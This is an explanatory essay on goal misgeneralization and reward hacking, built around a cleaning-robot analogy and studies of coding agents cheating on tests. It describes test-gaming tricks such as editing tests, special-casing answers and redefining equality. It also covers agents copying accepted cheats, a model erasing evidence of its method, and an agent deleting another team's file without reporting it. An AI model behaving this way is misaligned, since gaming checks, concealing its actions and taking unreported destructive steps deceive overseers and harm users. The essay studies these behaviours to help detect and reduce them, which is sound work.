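Ordinary training maximises the average score, so rare cases have little influence on it. Suppose a share α of the training homes are furnished, the rest are bare, and the reward measures what this owner wants. A thorough cleaner averages 7 points. A presentable one gets 7 in the bare homes and 1 in the furnished ones, which averages 7 − 6α, or 6.88 if 2% of the homes are furnished. Training seldom finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.2 points of the best score, it could produce either cleaner.

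Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this and studied an alternative. Their method applies minimax regret to the situations the agent might face, instead of the goals its owner might have:

1. The agent tries a batch of situations.
2. A second program, the *adversary*, estimates the agent's regret in each one, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible score.
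3. The adversary keeps the situations with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. Some versions also edit them to make new ones.

The adversary would fill a presentable cleaner's training with furnished homes, where the cleaner falls 6 points short of the best score. A cleaner that stays within 0.2 points of the best score in every home can cover up on at most 0.2/6, or about 3%, of its visits, even if it later works only in furnished homes.

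In two of the three maze games tested, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated it from the proxy. The third game required 1%. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each, produced the intended goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated it from the proxy.

Outside a maze, nobody knows the best possible score. When the same adversary estimated it from the agent's highest score so far, training with the adversary worked less well than ordinary training in the most complicated game, where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely got high scores by chance in the important levels, so the adversary underestimated how far the agent's score was from the best possible one.

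The method also needs a reward that is correct when the goals conflict. If the reward counts only visible dirt, covering up dirt in a furnished home scores 9 and cleaning thoroughly scores 7. The adversary would then treat thorough cleaning as a 2-point shortfall and train the cleaner to cover up dirt instead.

### Building a test

Whatever the training method, the owner still has to check the result. A reasonable procedure is:

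1. *Find a conflict.* Write down the proxy and the intended task, and look for a situation where the best action for one is bad for the other. In the apartment, that means a furnished room with plenty of dirt and a sofa it would fit under.
2. *Keep it out of training.* It is best to hold back whole kinds of cases. A cleaner trained on sofas may have learned only "never hide dirt under a sofa", so the owner should test it on closets and rugs.
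3. *Make it look ordinary.* A cleaner that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
4. *Inspect what people normally don't see*, after every test job.
5. *Count the cover-ups*, and compare the count with what a cleaner without the intended goal would produce.

An agent can score fairly well with the wrong goal, so its score should be compared with that of a simple program that isn't seeking the goal at all. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 56%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned to seek the coin. It could end up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

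The owner should also give the cleaner a similar job without the conflict, to check that it has the necessary skill. A cleaner that can't move the sofa needs different help from one that can move it but pushes dirt under it instead. If the owner uses a failed test to retrain the cleaner, the next check needs new cases, because the old one is now part of its training.

### How many inspections are enough

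Suppose the owner inspects 60 jobs at random and finds no cover-up. If the cleaner covers up in a fraction r of jobs, and the jobs are independent, then

P(no cover-up in 60 inspections) = (1 − r)^60

At r = 5%, the chance of passing all 60 inspections is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. A cleaner that covers up in at least 5% of jobs would pass them all less than 5% of the time, so the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. For n inspections without a cover-up, the upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

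| Inspections, all clean | Upper limit on the cover-up rate |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty inspections can easily miss a rare problem. A cleaner that covers up in one job in a hundred has a 55% chance of passing them all. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm. A cover-up loses this owner 6 points, so a 5% rate loses only 0.3 points per job on average. But nobody would accept a 5% rate of hidden faults in aircraft repairs.

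The limit also assumes that inspections find every cover-up. If they find only half, it doubles to about 10%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to jobs like the ones inspected. Suppose that only 6 of the 60 homes had dirt that the cleaner could have hidden. The other 54 inspections provide no evidence of what it does when it can hide dirt, and the 6 relevant ones are consistent with a cover-up rate of up to 39%. The owner could still expect few cover-ups in the same mix of homes, but not in a building where every apartment is full of furniture that could hide dirt. Sixty inspections of homes chosen as conflict cases would be much more informative about the cleaner's goal, though they wouldn't show how often such cases arise.

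### Programs that only pass the tests

Coding agents are the main example today, because much of their work comes with a ready-made proxy, the tests programmers write to run a piece of code and check its output. Passing the tests corresponds to looking clean, and a program that works corresponds to being clean.

An agent can pass tests honestly or by a trick, and someone usually has to read the code to find out which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making an honest pass impossible. It takes problems from two standard collections, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained exercises) and SWE-bench (faults in real software spread over many files), and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires 7 not to be prime. The agents' instructions give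 the description priority and forbid changing the tests, so every pass is a violation and the ideal score is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On the short exercises with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Agents used four kinds of trick:

- They edited the tests.
- They added a special case, such as returning "not prime" for 7 alone.
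- They counted how often the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly.
- They redefined what "equal" means, so that every comparison came out true.

Language models that read the records of these runs caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short exercises, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench problems. With a monitor that catches 42%, sixty runs without an alarm would imply a cheating rate below about 12%, instead of below 5%. Hiding the tests from the agents cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the agents do worse on the original problems. Letting them read the tests but not edit them preserved their performance, but prevented only the cheating that involved editing the tests.

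Those models are now old, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was no better. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model broke rules and exploited loopholes so often that the non-profit evaluator METR couldn't tell how capable it was.

In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

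Gray Swan and METR used different tests, so we can't use their results to measure how much OpenAI's models improved. But the 0.8% rate shows that an agent can be capable without cheating often. As with the 60 inspections, the low rate may not hold for kinds of work that the 25 scenarios leave out.

### Agents that copy one another

Inspections of different agents are not independent if the agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, in which coding agents saw a shared record of their teammates' submissions. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the exercises contained a faulty test that agents were told not to circumvent but could report.

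| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| An empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the grader accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer rejected | 34% |

The agents with an empty record knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated even though they had nobody to copy. The 4% and 94% figures can be compared directly. The other two come from different experiments, so they don't show how much rejecting a cheat helps.

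Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An owner who inspected 60 jobs before the first cover-up entered the record would therefore learn little about how the agents would behave the following week.

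The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among mathematics agents at Google DeepMind. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, without changing its text. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

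However, an agent that sees a trick in existing code doesn't always copy it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) gave Claude Code a small program with three tests that no honest solution could satisfy together. In some versions, the program already contained a trick that a colleague had supposedly approved. The agent didn't cheat in any of the 200 runs. In 80 of them, the trick was in the code it was working on, which puts the copying rate in such cases below about 4% with 95% confidence. The agent didn't remove the trick in any of those 80 runs either.

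Mawer thinks the results differ because agents learn from what a system accepts, and Vaid's agents knew that passing the tests was enough. The choice of models may also matter. Mawer tested only Claude models. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat, while other models were much more susceptible.

### Misreading the goal or not pursuing it

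A cleaner that hides dirt may have misread the request, or it may know what the owner wants and do something else. The simplest way to tell is to state the intention outright, change nothing else, and count how often it still hides dirt. If the owner says, "I want the hidden places clean too, even if it takes longer," a cleaner that had misread the request should now hide dirt in perhaps 5% of jobs, while one that already knew would still do so in 95%. With those rates, one more job gives a likelihood ratio of 19 for one explanation or the other.

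But the statement may also lead the cleaner to expect that the owner will soon look under the sofa. A cleaner that aims only for high ratings would then clean thoroughly, which would make it seem to have misread the request. The owner should therefore keep the apparent chance of an inspection the same before and after the statement.

Zhong and colleagues ran something close to this test. Their strictest instructions told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the problem, and not shape the code to pass. These are GPT-5's cheating rates on problems with contradictory tests:

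| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict instructions, short exercises | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, large software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions plus a way to end the job, large projects | 54% | 9% |

On the short exercises, nearly all of GPT-5's cheating disappeared once the instructions were clear, as we would expect if it had misread them. The loosest instructions had called for code that both followed the description and passed every test, which was impossible. On the large projects, clear instructions removed only 12 of the 66 percentage points of cheating.

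The other 54 aren't enough to show a settled preference for cheating, because the agents had to keep submitting work for a fixed number of turns, even after being told to stop. When the researchers let them end the job by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Both models seem to have cheated largely because they had no accepted way to report failure. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A cleaner whose only options are "done" and "try again" may likewise hide what it can't remove.

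*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small rerun of a METR task in which o3 had to speed up the training of a model. The model cheated in all 10 runs, and clarifying the instructions made no difference. An instruction that referred more to the situation reduced the cheating to 3 runs in 10, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The author also noticed signs that o3 knew it was being evaluated, so it may have treated the task as a puzzle about the scoring.

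Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent didn't misread its instructions, because an agent that believes it followed them has no obvious reason to hide what it did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR researchers studied an internal OpenAI model that was told to use particular software. The model didn't use it, and inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

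The owner could also ask the cleaner afterwards whether the cover-up was what they wanted. If the cleaner says no, it can at least recognise the intended task when asked. The same was true of the language model that handed over one object while saying the user wanted several. But this answer doesn't prove that the cleaner considered the question while it was working.

Other answers are harder to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, questioned models about their own attempts to cheat. The models didn't consistently admit to these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, but a model making an excuse could give the same answer. An agent's behavior after a clear instruction is therefore better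 evidence of its goal than its explanation of an unclear one.

### How much better inference would help

A model that inferred intentions perfectly would behave as if the owner had always stated them, so the drop in cheating when the owner does state them gives a rough estimate of how much cheating better inference could prevent. For GPT-5, the drop was 91 of 92 percentage points on the short exercises, but only 12 of 66, or about 18%, on the large projects. The second estimate may be too low, because even strict instructions can leave doubts about what the owner wants from complicated software.

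Better inference could also make the remaining cover-ups harder to find. A cleaner that understands its owner well can predict that they will check the closet but won't move the sofa. If its goal is a high rating, it can use that prediction to hide the dirt under the sofa.

A robot trained in an assistance game could still learn an unintended goal, even though the designers chose the person's own reward as its only reward. Training rewards a system for what it does in the training situations. CoinRun's agents, for example, learned to run right even though they were rewarded only for getting coins.

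If an agent keeps cheating after a clear instruction, the more promising remedies change what it gains by cheating. Developers can hide some of the tests, reward honest reports of failure, and remove earlier cheats from shared code before other agents learn from them. An owner who finds dirt under the sofa should still start by saying that it matters, because that takes one sentence and the owner can check at the next inspection whether it was enough.
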